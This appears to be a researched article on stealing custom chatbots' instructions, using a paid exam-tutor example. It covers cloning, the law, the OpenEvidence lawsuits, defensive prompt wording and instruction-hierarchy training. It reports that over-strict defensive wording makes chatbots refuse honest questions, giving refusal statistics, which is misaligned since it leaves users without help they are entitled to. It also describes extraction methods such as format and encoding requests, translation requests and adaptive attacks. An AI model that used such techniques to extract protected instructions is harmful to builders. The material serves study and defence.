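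A builder who charges users directly can also lose income to a cheaper clone. Suppose 100 students pay the examiner $5 a month, and a clone appears at $2. If 20 students leave, the examiner's income falls from $500 to $400. If the examiner keeps all 100 by cutting the price to $3, income falls to $300. The copier can charge less because they did not spend years developing the guide.

### Evidence of copied chatbots

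Imitation was common in chatbot stores by 2024. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched six major platforms and found 3,509 squatting apps, which have names very similar to a popular app's, and 9,575 cases of cloning, in which an app does much the same job as another. To find squatting apps, they used 14 techniques to generate variations on the names of the 1,000 top apps, then searched for apps that used those variations. To find clones, they combined Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) with a language model's comparison of meaning.

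These counts do not measure how often anyone extracted a builder's instructions. Two people can independently build a chemistry tutor and describe it in similar words. A copier can also imitate a chatbot's public description without seeing its instructions, and a squatter needs only the name. A search for similar apps could also miss real theft, because a copier who extracts the instructions can then rewrite the name and description.

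There is more direct evidence on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where users have posted collections of instructions extracted from custom GPTs. Anyone who wants to copy a chatbot in one of these collections can get its instructions with almost no effort. However, the collections also contain plenty of text that nobody would pay for, and a published prompt does not show that anyone used it to build a rival.

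The missing measurement is s, the share of users that clones take. Counting clones is not enough to estimate it, because a store could contain thousands that nobody opens, or a single one that takes half of a popular tutoring chatbot's users. Researchers would need usage figures for an original before and after a clone appeared, and for similar chatbots that nobody had cloned. Platforms have the conversation counts for this, but outsiders would first have to establish which chatbots are clones.

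### Impostors and malicious builders

A squatting app can harm the users it attracts as well as the builder it imitates. Xie and colleagues found malicious behaviour, such as phishing, malware and aggressive advertising, in 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones they sampled. The rates may differ because most cloners want to offer the same service as the original, while many squatters only need users to click on a familiar name.

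In September 2026, attackers imitated OpenAI with a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6", a name that sounds like an official model, according to *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026). It was hosted on ChatGPT's real website, and some victims reached it through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT". Whatever they typed, the chatbot replied that ChatGPT was having problems and offered a link to a backup site. That site showed a fake security check with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed software that gave the attackers control of the computer.

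The security company Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected to the fake site but could confirm only two that started with the custom GPT. OpenAI reportedly removed one GPT on 25 September, and researchers found another from the same campaign two days later. The chatbot did what its builder wanted and the users were the victims, so this was not prompt injection. Such attacks still hurt honest builders, because someone who has come across one malicious GPT has less reason to try a stranger's exam tutor.

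### Does a builder need secrecy to keep users?

Many successful products have no secret for a rival to steal. Anyone can read a popular cookbook's recipes, and people still buy the book because they know the author or because the shop displays it by the door. A tutoring chatbot might keep its students because the examiner is well known, because it ranks high in the store or because the examiner updates it when the syllabus changes. If so, having its text copied would do limited damage.

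*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* has some evidence on each of these. The researchers took the 1,000 most used GPTs in each of eight categories, kept those with more than ten ratings and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the GPTs. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. Depending on the category, the number of conversations had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.71 with the number of ratings, and of −0.15 to 0.07 with the average rating.

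The first result is almost inevitable, because a GPT with more users has more people who can rate it. The second is more informative. Among popular GPTs, higher-rated ones did not get noticeably more use. A clone that works as well as the original may therefore attract few users if it is hard to find. But the result also suggests that a reputation based on good ratings does little to protect the original. The weak correlation may be partly due to the sample, since a GPT that users found useless would probably not have reached the top 1,000.

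For upkeep, the researchers calculated an update ratio:

time since the last update / time since the GPT was created

A GPT created 100 days ago and last edited 25 days ago scores 0.25, and one not edited since its first day scores 1. In every category, the 100 most used GPTs had the lowest average scores, between 0.25 and 0.55. Random samples averaged between 0.63 and 0.77, and GPTs with fewer than 20 conversations averaged between 0.83 and 0.96. This fits the idea that upkeep attracts users, but builders also have more reason to update a GPT that people already use. Separating the two effects would have required tracking usage before and after each update.

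Even if keeping the guide up to date attracts users, it protects the examiner only temporarily, because the copier can extract the guide again each time the examiner revises it for a new syllabus. Reputation also gives limited protection, because a squatter can exploit it by choosing nearly the same name. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* also criticised the store for not showing users one another's feedback. Without that feedback, it was harder for a student to find out which of two chemistry tutors was the original.

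Low pay is probably a better explanation than theft for why the GPT Store never became a business for most builders. OpenAI paid only a small test group, so most builders received nothing from the store whether or not anyone copied them. The tutor example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose the examiner spent 60 hours preparing the tutor, worth $1,200 at $20 an hour, and spends two hours a month on upkeep, worth $40. At 5 cents per conversation, the examiner recovers the $1,200 in just under six months without a clone and in seven and a half months with one. At 1 cent, recovering it takes ten years even without a clone.

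However, low pay also makes a builder more vulnerable to theft. If upkeep costs U a month, it stops being worthwhile once clones take more than this share of conversations:

1 − U / (N × w)

At 5 cents per conversation, the examiner can lose 84% of the tutor's conversations before this happens, but at 1 cent the limit is 20%, which is the share the single clone in the example takes. Four clones that each took 20% of the original's conversations would leave the examiner with $50 a month at 5 cents, the same as at 1 cent with no clones. A market that pays well can probably survive some copying, but it also gives more people a reason to copy. Nobody has published the usage data that would show which effect is larger.

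### What the law protects

US law offers a builder several possible claims against a copier, and each fits custom chatbots imperfectly.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal statute, protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that someone acquired the secret by improper means. The statute counts misrepresentation as improper, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made.

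The marking guide is the kind of information this law was written for, but the examiner has connected it to a chatbot that may recite it to any student who asks in the right way. The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether confidential details can still be a trade secret if a language model freely provides them. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that companies have answered by comparing their prompts to ordinary software. A program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, can remain a trade secret after the company has sold the compiled version, which runs on a computer but is hard for people to read. The comparison helps the builder only partly, because working back from a compiled program takes skill and rarely recovers the original text, while a chatbot can print its instructions word for word.

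It is also unclear what counts as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy. A builder who wrote nothing about secrecy has a weak case, and one who only told the chatbot to refuse may not have a much stronger one, given how often such chatbots have leaked. Gershenson and Pope foresee a possible arms race in which companies have to keep improving their protection to show that their information is not easy to obtain, and they warn that companies could spend too much on it. An individual builder, such as a retired examiner, would find that expense harder to absorb than a company would.

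Copyright protects the examiner's wording but not the teaching method it describes. A clone that contains the marking guide word for word probably infringes, but a rival tutor whose builder has reworded the two-hint rule probably does not, even if it behaves the same way. Very short instructions may not be original enough to protect. One fairly cheap remedy is a takedown notice, which asks the platform to remove infringing material without a lawsuit. But the clone's instructions are hidden too, so the examiner may have to extract them to check whether they match. Finding an odd detail from the original in the clone, such as a limit of exactly 340 words per reply, would help to prove copying.

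A builder can also set terms of use that forbid users to extract the instructions, and such terms help show that the builder tried to keep the text secret. But a student who opens a custom GPT has accepted OpenAI's terms, not the examiner's. The examiner would have to sell access through their own website to have students accept separate terms. Courts have also held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself make reverse engineering an improper way to learn a trade secret.

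In all of these cases, the examiner would first need to know whom to sue. OpenAI does not let builders read users' conversations, so the examiner has no record of who extracted the guide. At the sums in the worked example, a lawsuit would also cost more than the examiner recovered, even if winning were certain.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

The best-known legal test of prompt injection involved companies with far more money at stake. OpenEvidence runs an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions. According to Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos to Protect AI Works*, the company was valued at $1 billion when it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used dozens of prompt injections to try to obtain the tool's system prompt. In June, it filed similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity, an online platform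 for doctors.

OpenEvidence could see what users typed, so it had evidence that a builder of a custom GPT would lack. Its complaint against Pathway quoted messages that it attributed to one of Pathway's founders. Some of these messages added a request for the prompt to an ordinary question about a drug. One of those replaced a letter with a digit, possibly to get past a filter.

OpenEvidence also restricted its tool to medical professionals and accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get in. Misrepresentation is legally an improper means, so this allegation gave OpenEvidence an argument that did not depend on whether prompt injection itself is improper. The builder of a public custom GPT may not have that argument, because an attacker can use the GPT without pretending to be anyone.

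Pathway moved to dismiss the case on 16 June 2025. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, it argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any non-public information, and that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. It also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, does not cover public websites. Many lawyers would have liked a ruling on these points. The attorneys and law professors interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the case.

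All three suits ended without a decision on whether a system prompt obtained by injection is a trade secret:

| Defendant | OpenEvidence sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | Dropped on 23 October 2025, after Doximity had bought Pathway |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Settlement, reported to the court on 31 October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025 | Settlement in October 2026 |

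The dismissal of the Pathway suit left OpenEvidence free to sue again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity. The terms of its settlement with Veracity were not immediately available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

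The Doximity case went furthest. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, the original complaint accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors to get the system to reveal proprietary code. Doximity denied the allegations and, in September 2025, asked the judge to dismiss the suit as an attempt to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. It also countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices.

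OpenEvidence later dropped the trade-secret claim but continued to sue for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, the claim that Doximity had profited unfairly at its expense. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to proceed, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). A ruling at that stage means that the allegations could support the claims if true, but it does not establish that Doximity did anything wrong.

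The companies settled while still exchanging evidence, when OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important messages. They reached an agreement in principle on 15 October 2026 and asked the court the next day to dismiss all claims and counterclaims permanently. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports the settlement. A builder who wants to sue over extracted instructions therefore has no judgment from these cases to rely on. The claims that survived longest also depended on a contract with the user and control over who can log in, which a custom GPT's builder usually lacks.

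## Defensive wording added by the builder

Defensive wording is any sentence in the builder's instructions that tells the chatbot to refuse extraction or override. It is the builder's easiest protection to add, since it takes a few minutes and no programming. In the 2024 test of 10,000 custom GPTs, the researchers classified about a fifth as protected this way.

### What builders can write

The simplest defensive wording is a ban on disclosure, such as a rule that the tutor must never reveal its instructions or the marking guide. Builders often add a fixed sentence that the chatbot must use to refuse requests for this material, which gives it less opportunity to explain itself and accidentally reveal something. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* recommends both for knowledge files, along with rules against sharing file names and download links.

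A builder can also list suspicious requests. The examiner might tell the tutor to refuse to translate, summarise or encode its instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave some of their test chatbots such a list, which named known extraction techniques.

A reminder comes after the user's message. In the version that *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) calls a "sandwich", the developer encloses the untrusted text in markers and repeats the task after it, so the model reads the task last. The examiner cannot do this in a custom GPT, because the platform assembles the input and puts the builder's instructions before the conversation. A reminder needs a program between the user and the model, while the builder can type the other forms into the instructions box. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) uses "sandwich defense" to mean putting safety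 sentences before and after the rest of the instructions. The examiner could do this in a custom GPT.

The builder can also add fake secrets to the prompt as decoys. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to protect a secret in a system prompt. All three winning defences used decoys. Attackers responded by collecting the fakes and telling the model to ignore them. Decoys suit a password better than a tutor's rules, because a chatbot given false rules might follow them.

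Limiting the chatbot to its subject may also help. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) studied an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Players facing GPT-4 passed an average of 1.73 levels when the chatbot would discuss anything, and 1.37 when it kept to certain topics.

### Four experts against four protected chatbots

*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* includes a small test of defensive wording against skilled attackers. The researchers built four custom GPTs, each meant to protect a copy of the instructions for DALL·E, OpenAI's image-making GPT. Two held this text in their instructions and two in an attached file, and one of each pair had the code interpreter. All four combined a ban on disclosure with a fixed refusal, based on wording that was popular at the time.

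Four of the researchers, all experienced in such attacks, had up to ten attempts at each target. They knew the file's name and whether the code interpreter was on. The table shows how many attempts each researcher needed.

| Expert | Instructions, code interpreter off | Instructions, code interpreter on | File, code interpreter off | File, code interpreter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 7 | 4 | 3 |
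| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Failed | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Failed | 9 | 6 | 5 |

At least one expert broke each target, but three of the four experts failed to extract the instructions when the code interpreter was off. According to the paper's main text, the experts got past the wording in "all the cases", but the table has three failures in 16.

On the hardest target, the experts made 39 attempts and succeeded once, a rate of about 2.6%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would need about 27 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once and about 89 for a 90% chance. One success is a weak basis for these estimates. It may also have been only partial, because the request asked the chatbot to repeat "something" from its instructions, while a similar request on other targets asked for everything.

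One request, with small changes, worked on all four targets, and an attacker with no expertise could copy it. The defensive wording in the file targets banned sharing the file but did not mention the instructions. When experts asked for the instructions, the chatbot sometimes treated the file as part of the instructions and revealed it.

### The same text in another format

A chatbot that refuses to reveal its instructions may still supply them when the request is presented as a formatting task. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested this on seven models. They wrote 80 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, each containing something confidential. They kept the 46 sets that direct requests failed to extract, then asked for the same text in 13 other formats.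 These included layouts that programs use for settings, such as YAML and TOML, and codes such as Morse and Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits.

Requests for configuration file formats worked best. GPT-4.1-mini leaked something in 96% of cases when asked for YAML, but in only 9% when asked for Base64. The researchers suggest that models don't refuse such requests because they treat them as harmless reformatting. Even adding one word to the TOML request, so that it asked for a TOML comment, consistently made it more successful.

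The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite each set of instructions once. In their example, the original said that a key was strictly confidential and that the chatbot must not reveal, repeat or refer to it. The new version had four numbered rules, none of which mentioned a format. They told the chatbot not to reveal any part of the key, not to acknowledge that it exists, to refuse any request that would expose it, and to put this rule above all others.

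The table shows how often the models leaked before and after the rewriting. The averages are calculated from the published rates for the 13 formats.

| Model | Average of 13 formats, before | Average, after | Most effective format, before | Most effective format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 15% | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 13% | 87% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 3% | 63% | 13% |
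| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 41% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral Small | 48% | 5% | 76% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 53% | 14% | 83% | 57% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 29% | 5% | 59% | 29% |

Rewriting lowered the average attack success rate on every model, though only slightly on Llama 3 8B, where three formats became more effective. An attacker can try all 13 formats in a few minutes, so the last column is a better guide to the remaining risk than the average. On three of the models, the best format still worked more than half the time.

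These rates count any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so complete copies were probably rarer. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote the instructions and judged the replies. People checked a sample of its judgements, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed with it. The published rates for the last three models also match totals of only 29, 30 and 34 sets of instructions, not 46. None of the seven models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the rates may not apply to a current custom GPT.

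### Why wording stops casual requests but guarantees nothing

Defensive wording can look almost perfect when tested against only a few fixed requests. Das and colleagues sent three extraction requests to five models with three collections of system prompts. Without protection, the requests succeeded 46% to 99% of the time on GPT-4 and 29% to 80% of the time on GPT-4.1. Adding a safety instruction reduced the success rate to 0% on both models, but the requests still worked 65% to 75% of the time on a version of Gemma 2.

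Those results probably overstate how well the wording works. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the reply had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, so a partial leak counted as a successful defence. With the safety instruction in place, the three requests also have identical success rates in every row of the results, which suggests that the researchers did not measure each one separately.

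Still, a ban probably does stop most curious students. If the tutor's instructions include a rule against revealing them, a refusal becomes a much more likely reply to a plain request. The trouble is that the examiner has to choose the wording before seeing any messages, while an attacker can choose a message to suit the wording. Let L(d, u) be the chance that message u extracts the instructions despite defensive wording d. A test with fixed messages measures the average of L(d, u) over those messages. A persistent attacker looks for

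max<sub>u</sub> L(d, u)

which is the success rate of the best message anyone can find. Good wording can lower the average a great deal and the maximum much less. On GPT-4.1-mini, rewriting cut the average by more than half but the best format's success rate by only a third.

Even a reminder placed after the untrusted text has this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested reminders, and a related defence that marks untrusted text, on AI agents doing simulated office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step required before the user's task. Repeating the task didn't help, because the agent still appeared to be working on it. The paper tested override, not extraction,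 but it covered a kind of wording that the examiner can't even use.

A builder who lists suspicious requests has to anticipate what the attacker will ask. In the 2024 contest, one team asked chatbots for help preventing a leak, such as a short program to remove the secret from text. The program often contained the secret. The team also asked for replies that began with a refusal and then helped anyway. Both requests clearly fall under a rule against revealing the secret, but neither looks like a direct request for it.

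Defensive wording may fail even when it anticipates the right request. The instructions in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* banned translation, yet many models revealed the code in response to a translation request. The ban was only more text in the same input. Li and colleagues found that adding a ban made automated extraction harder but didn't stop it. The share of key terms ExtraHero recovered fell from 50% to 15%.

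### Legitimate questions that get refused

Stricter wording can make a chatbot refuse honest users. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* found that some of the custom GPTs that resisted its attacks seemed to react to words such as "list", "output" and "ignore". But a chemistry student has good reasons to ask a tutoring chatbot to list the oxidation states of iron or ignore the spectator ions.

A secrecy rule can also make a chatbot refuse requests that wouldn't reveal the secret. Guo and colleagues' training data includes an example in which a chatbot must protect a PIN and a user asks for a made-up one for testing. A tutoring chatbot that must not discuss its marking guide might refuse to explain why an answer lost a mark.

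Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block many honest requests, because most messages are honest. Suppose one message in 500 is an extraction attempt, and the tutor refuses 90% of those and 2% of all other messages. In 10,000 messages, it would correctly refuse 18 attacks and wrongly refuse about 200 honest requests.

Nobody has published the real figures for custom GPTs, but other kinds of cautionary wording have been studied. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that told models to consider possible harm before answering. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused 13.3% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, up from 2.3%, and GPT-oss-20b refused 11.7%, up from 4.7%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the effect of such wording varied greatly between models, so the examiner would have to repeat the check each time OpenAI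 changed the model behind the tutor.

Counting refusals can miss other ways that defensive wording makes a chatbot less useful. *Gandalf the Red* compared replies to ordinary requests with and without wording that protected a password. Long, detailed protective wording made replies significantly shorter and changed their content, while short wording had a smaller effect. Shorter replies aren't always worse, but the examiner could lose useful explanations even if the chatbot never refused a request. The organisers of the 2024 contest checked defences for usefulness and accepted only 44 of the 72 submitted. Many defences also used software filters, but attackers got past all 44 accepted ones at least once.

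To check the tutor's defensive wording, the examiner could collect 50 real student questions, including some about marking and some that ask for a translation or a list, and run them with and without the wording. This would show the most obvious ways the wording harms the tutor's answers.

### Turning off the code interpreter

Turning off the code interpreter is a stronger defense than adding a rule against using it to reveal files, because a message can get the model to break a rule but can't make it use a tool that the platform has not connected.

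In the test with four experts, turning the tool off made the instructions much harder to extract. With it on, the experts used it to get around the defensive wording and succeeded in four of 23 attempts, compared with one of 39 with it off. Turning the tool off also helps protect whole files, which Shen and colleagues could download only from GPTs that had it on.

The chatbot can still quote the file's text. With the code interpreter off, all four experts obtained the text in a total of 19 attempts, compared with 13 when it was on.

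Without the code interpreter, the chatbot can't run programs to analyse spreadsheets, draw graphs from data or convert files for download. The exam tutor could still set questions, mark written answers and give hints, but it could not plot a student's titration results or check a long calculation by running code. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* recommends turning the tool off when the chatbot doesn't need it, and advises builders never to put confidential information in the instructions or files. The examiner can easily follow the first recommendation, but following the second would mean removing the marking guide that students pay for.

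## Training models to rank the builder's instructions above the user's

Defensive wording only works if the model gives the builder's text more weight than the user's. Developers try to train models to do this, and researchers call the resulting ranking an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in "kernel mode", with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposed similar levels for instructions, so that a model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

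The comparison is imperfect because an operating system enforces its levels with fixed rules, while a model has only learned a tendency to rank some instructions above others.

### Where the builder stands

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Willison (2024) quoted the first edition's rule that when developer and user conflict, "the developer message should take precedence". In its announcement of that edition, OpenAI described the developer as someone using the API. The builder of a custom GPT does the same job through a web form, so the builder's instructions naturally belong at the developer level.

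By late 2025 the Model Spec had levels called root, system, developer and user, as UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists them. For the exam tutor, they would work roughly like this:

| Level | Source of the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Never explain how to make a nerve agent |
| System | OpenAI's instructions for a particular product | When to use the code interpreter |
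| Developer | The examiner | Give two hints before any solution |
| User | The student | Use simpler words |

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. The tutor can give two hints in simple words, so it should obey both the examiner and the student.

Text returned by tools ranks below the user's messages. If a builder puts rules against extraction in a knowledge file, and the platform labels retrieved passages as tool output, those rules have less authority than what the user types.

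Under the October 2025 edition, by OpenAI (2025), the model should also treat a developer's customised instructions as confidential, even if the developer has not asked for that. It should not reveal them word for word or in a form that lets someone reconstruct them. When it refuses, it should neither confirm nor deny what they contain. Harmless facts, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, are not secret. By this standard, a paraphrase of the two-hint rule is a leak, although many of the tests described earlier would not have counted it as one.

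Similarly, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives more trust to "operators", who build products on Claude, than to users. Claude may decline to share a system prompt, but it should basically never lie. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. A tutor built on Claude could keep the marking guide private, but it should still tell a student that it won't write coursework.

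### How conflicts become training examples

For this training, developers need conversations in which instructions conflict and a way to tell good replies from bad ones. *The Instruction Hierarchy* trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conversations with three levels of authority, first using example replies and then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, the training taught the model to follow compatible requests and ignore lower-level ones that opposed the original task or had nothing to do with it.

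A student might make a compatible request, such as asking the tutor to use short sentences, and the tutor should follow it. The tutor should still give a hint when a student makes an opposing request, such as demanding the full solution. To write that reply, a developer can delete the demand and have the model answer the rest of the message. The compatible examples are meant to keep the model from learning a cruder rule, such as ignoring the student whenever the examiner has given instructions.

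*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* uses conflicts between two text-processing instructions, each of which a short Python program can carry out, so there is no need to judge replies. Suppose the builder says to reverse the order of the words, the user says to put them in capitals, and the text is "iron rusts slowly". The programs produce "slowly rusts iron" and "IRON RUSTS SLOWLY", and the first is the reply to prefer because it follows the builder's instruction.

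Pairs like this suit a method called direct preference optimization. Let x be the conversation, b the reply that obeys the builder and u the reply that obeys the user. Training reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(b | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(b | x) ) − log( π(u | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(u | x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π<sub>0</sub> is the same probability before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss depends on the ratios. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes b twice as likely and u half as likely, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

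*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to five levels, which gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict. It also builds severity into the loss, counting violations at the top as more severe. That makes sense for safety, but a model trained this way learns the platform's rules more firmly than the examiner's.

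### IH-Challenge

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with IH-Challenge, a set of reinforcement learning tasks. Guo and colleagues describe three difficulties. A model may break a rule because it is unable to follow it, rather than because it ranks someone else's instructions higher. Some conflicts between instructions are subtle. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing nearly everything.

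IH-Challenge uses tasks whose answers a program can check. While training goes on, an attacker generates new messages against the current version of the model, so the model can't just memorise a fixed list. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The results that OpenAI published include these, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
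| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tutor told by the developer to withhold an answer | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Chat preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

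The first row matters most to a builder. After training, the model wrongly followed the user's instructions in about one conflict in twenty, down from one in six. Needless refusals improved only on IH-Challenge's own tasks and not on TensorTrust, a separate test, so that result is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI reports no loss of ability in science or mathematics, but both chat scores fell. The trained model was somewhat less pleasant to talk to, and an examiner who charges students for access might notice the difference.

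Models also learn some of this ranking without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in ordinary training conversations, the model's replies nearly always obey the system prompt, so the model learns to obey any text with that label. But if the platform's software mistakenly puts a stranger's text under a privileged label, that text gains more influence over the model, and training the model to follow the ranking more closely increases that influence.

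### What the system cards measure

According to news reports, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* attributes the figures to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a system card (a safety report on a model) dated 7 October 2026.

Two earlier cards explain the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "direct" and "indirect" in the usual sense, so the direct score covers a student's attacks on the tutor. The attacker in both tests is GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In each test it controls a single message, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The score is the share of its attempts that fail, so 99.99% means roughly one attempt in 10,000 succeeded.

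| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 99.79% | 95.80% |

The direct score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the 0.05% failure rate in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which also reports a 2.94% failure rate on indirect attacks for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna's rate is higher, at 4.20%, though OpenAI may have made GPT-Red stronger between the two tests.

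For the exam tutor, the direct score is more relevant unless students upload files that contain hidden instructions. The gap between Sol and Luna also matters, because paying ChatGPT users got Sol in October and free users got Luna. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 7,000 for a 50% chance of success against Sol, but only about 330 against Luna. If the tutor runs on whichever model the student's account offers, an attacker can use a free account to target Luna.

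None of these figures measures the rate of extraction alone. The Astra card gives one average for all direct attacks, and the rate for a particular kind of attack could be higher. If 2% of the attempts had been requests for the builder's instructions, and every success had been among them, the failure rate for extraction would be 0.5%. The single-message limit also leaves out students who succeed by pressing the tutor repeatedly over several turns.

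Later models have not improved on every measure. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had got worse and partly compensated by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. A builder therefore can't assume the next model will be at least as resistant as the last. However, jailbreaks break the platform's rules, so this decline does not show that builders' rules became weaker.

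### Why a near-perfect score can coexist with leaks

GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on Connectors, a fixed set of known indirect attacks, compared with 0.649 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But GPT-Red, which could look for new attacks, succeeded in 3.77% of its indirect attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since dropped Connectors because recent models score too high on it for the results to distinguish them.

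The results of a fixed test also depend on which models its prompts were written to defeat. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test uses prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak, but nobody had chosen those prompts because they worked on Astra. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores do not represent ordinary use.

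GPT-Red is a better test, but it isn't independent, because OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and then measured how well the model resisted it. OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6. A model trained this way can become very good at resisting GPT-Red's attacks without resisting other attacks as well. The Astra card allows a rough check, because the security company Gray Swan also tested the models with 1,810 indirect attacks selected from its own competitions.

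| Indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

The two rows use different units, but this explains little of the gap. If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's figures convert to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The scenarios also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the training seems to have helped much more against OpenAI's own attacker than against attacks from elsewhere.

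*The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 paper whose attacks also defeated reminders placed after untrusted text, tested 12 published defences, some of which relied on training. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

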